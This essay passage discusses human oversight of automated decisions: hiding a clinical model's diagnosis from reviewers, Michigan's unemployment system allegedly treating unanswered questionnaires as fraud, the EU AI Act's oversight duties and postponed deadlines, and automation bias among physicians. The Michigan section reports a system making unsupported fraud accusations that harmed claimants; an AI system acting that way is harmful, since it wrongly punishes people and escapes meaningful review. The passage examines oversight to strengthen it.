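Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the model's diagnosis and reasoning from clinicians by default, and showing only the evidence and an alert that the case scored poorly. This makes sense because the cases sent for review can contain nearly all the errors, as they did for the common acute conditions. But clinicians who can't see the diagnosis have to make their own, which saves less time. The study also didn't test the interface with clinicians.

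### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment system accused people of fraud without adequate evidence. Afane and colleagues report that at least one person it falsely accused took her own life after being charged $50,000 in penalties.

The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) alleged that when the system flagged a possible problem, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. A federal appeals court summarised these allegations when deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, but did not rule on whether they were true.

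If the allegations are right, the system made the same kind of mistake as a model that treats a blank item as a failed requirement. A missing reply might mean the person never saw the questionnaire. A gate that required recorded evidence of deliberate deception would have left the item open and blocked the accusation. A caseworker would have had to contact the claimant before the state could take any wages or tax refunds. A caseworker who saw only the word "fraud" and a button to confirm it might have prevented far fewer false accusations than the gate.

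### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

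For benefits systems, the duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to evaluate its output, and they still did worse when its advice contained errors. An office could test its oversight by occasionally adding known errors to the suggestions its reviewers see and counting how many they catch. It would need a safeguard to stop any resulting wrong decision from taking effect.
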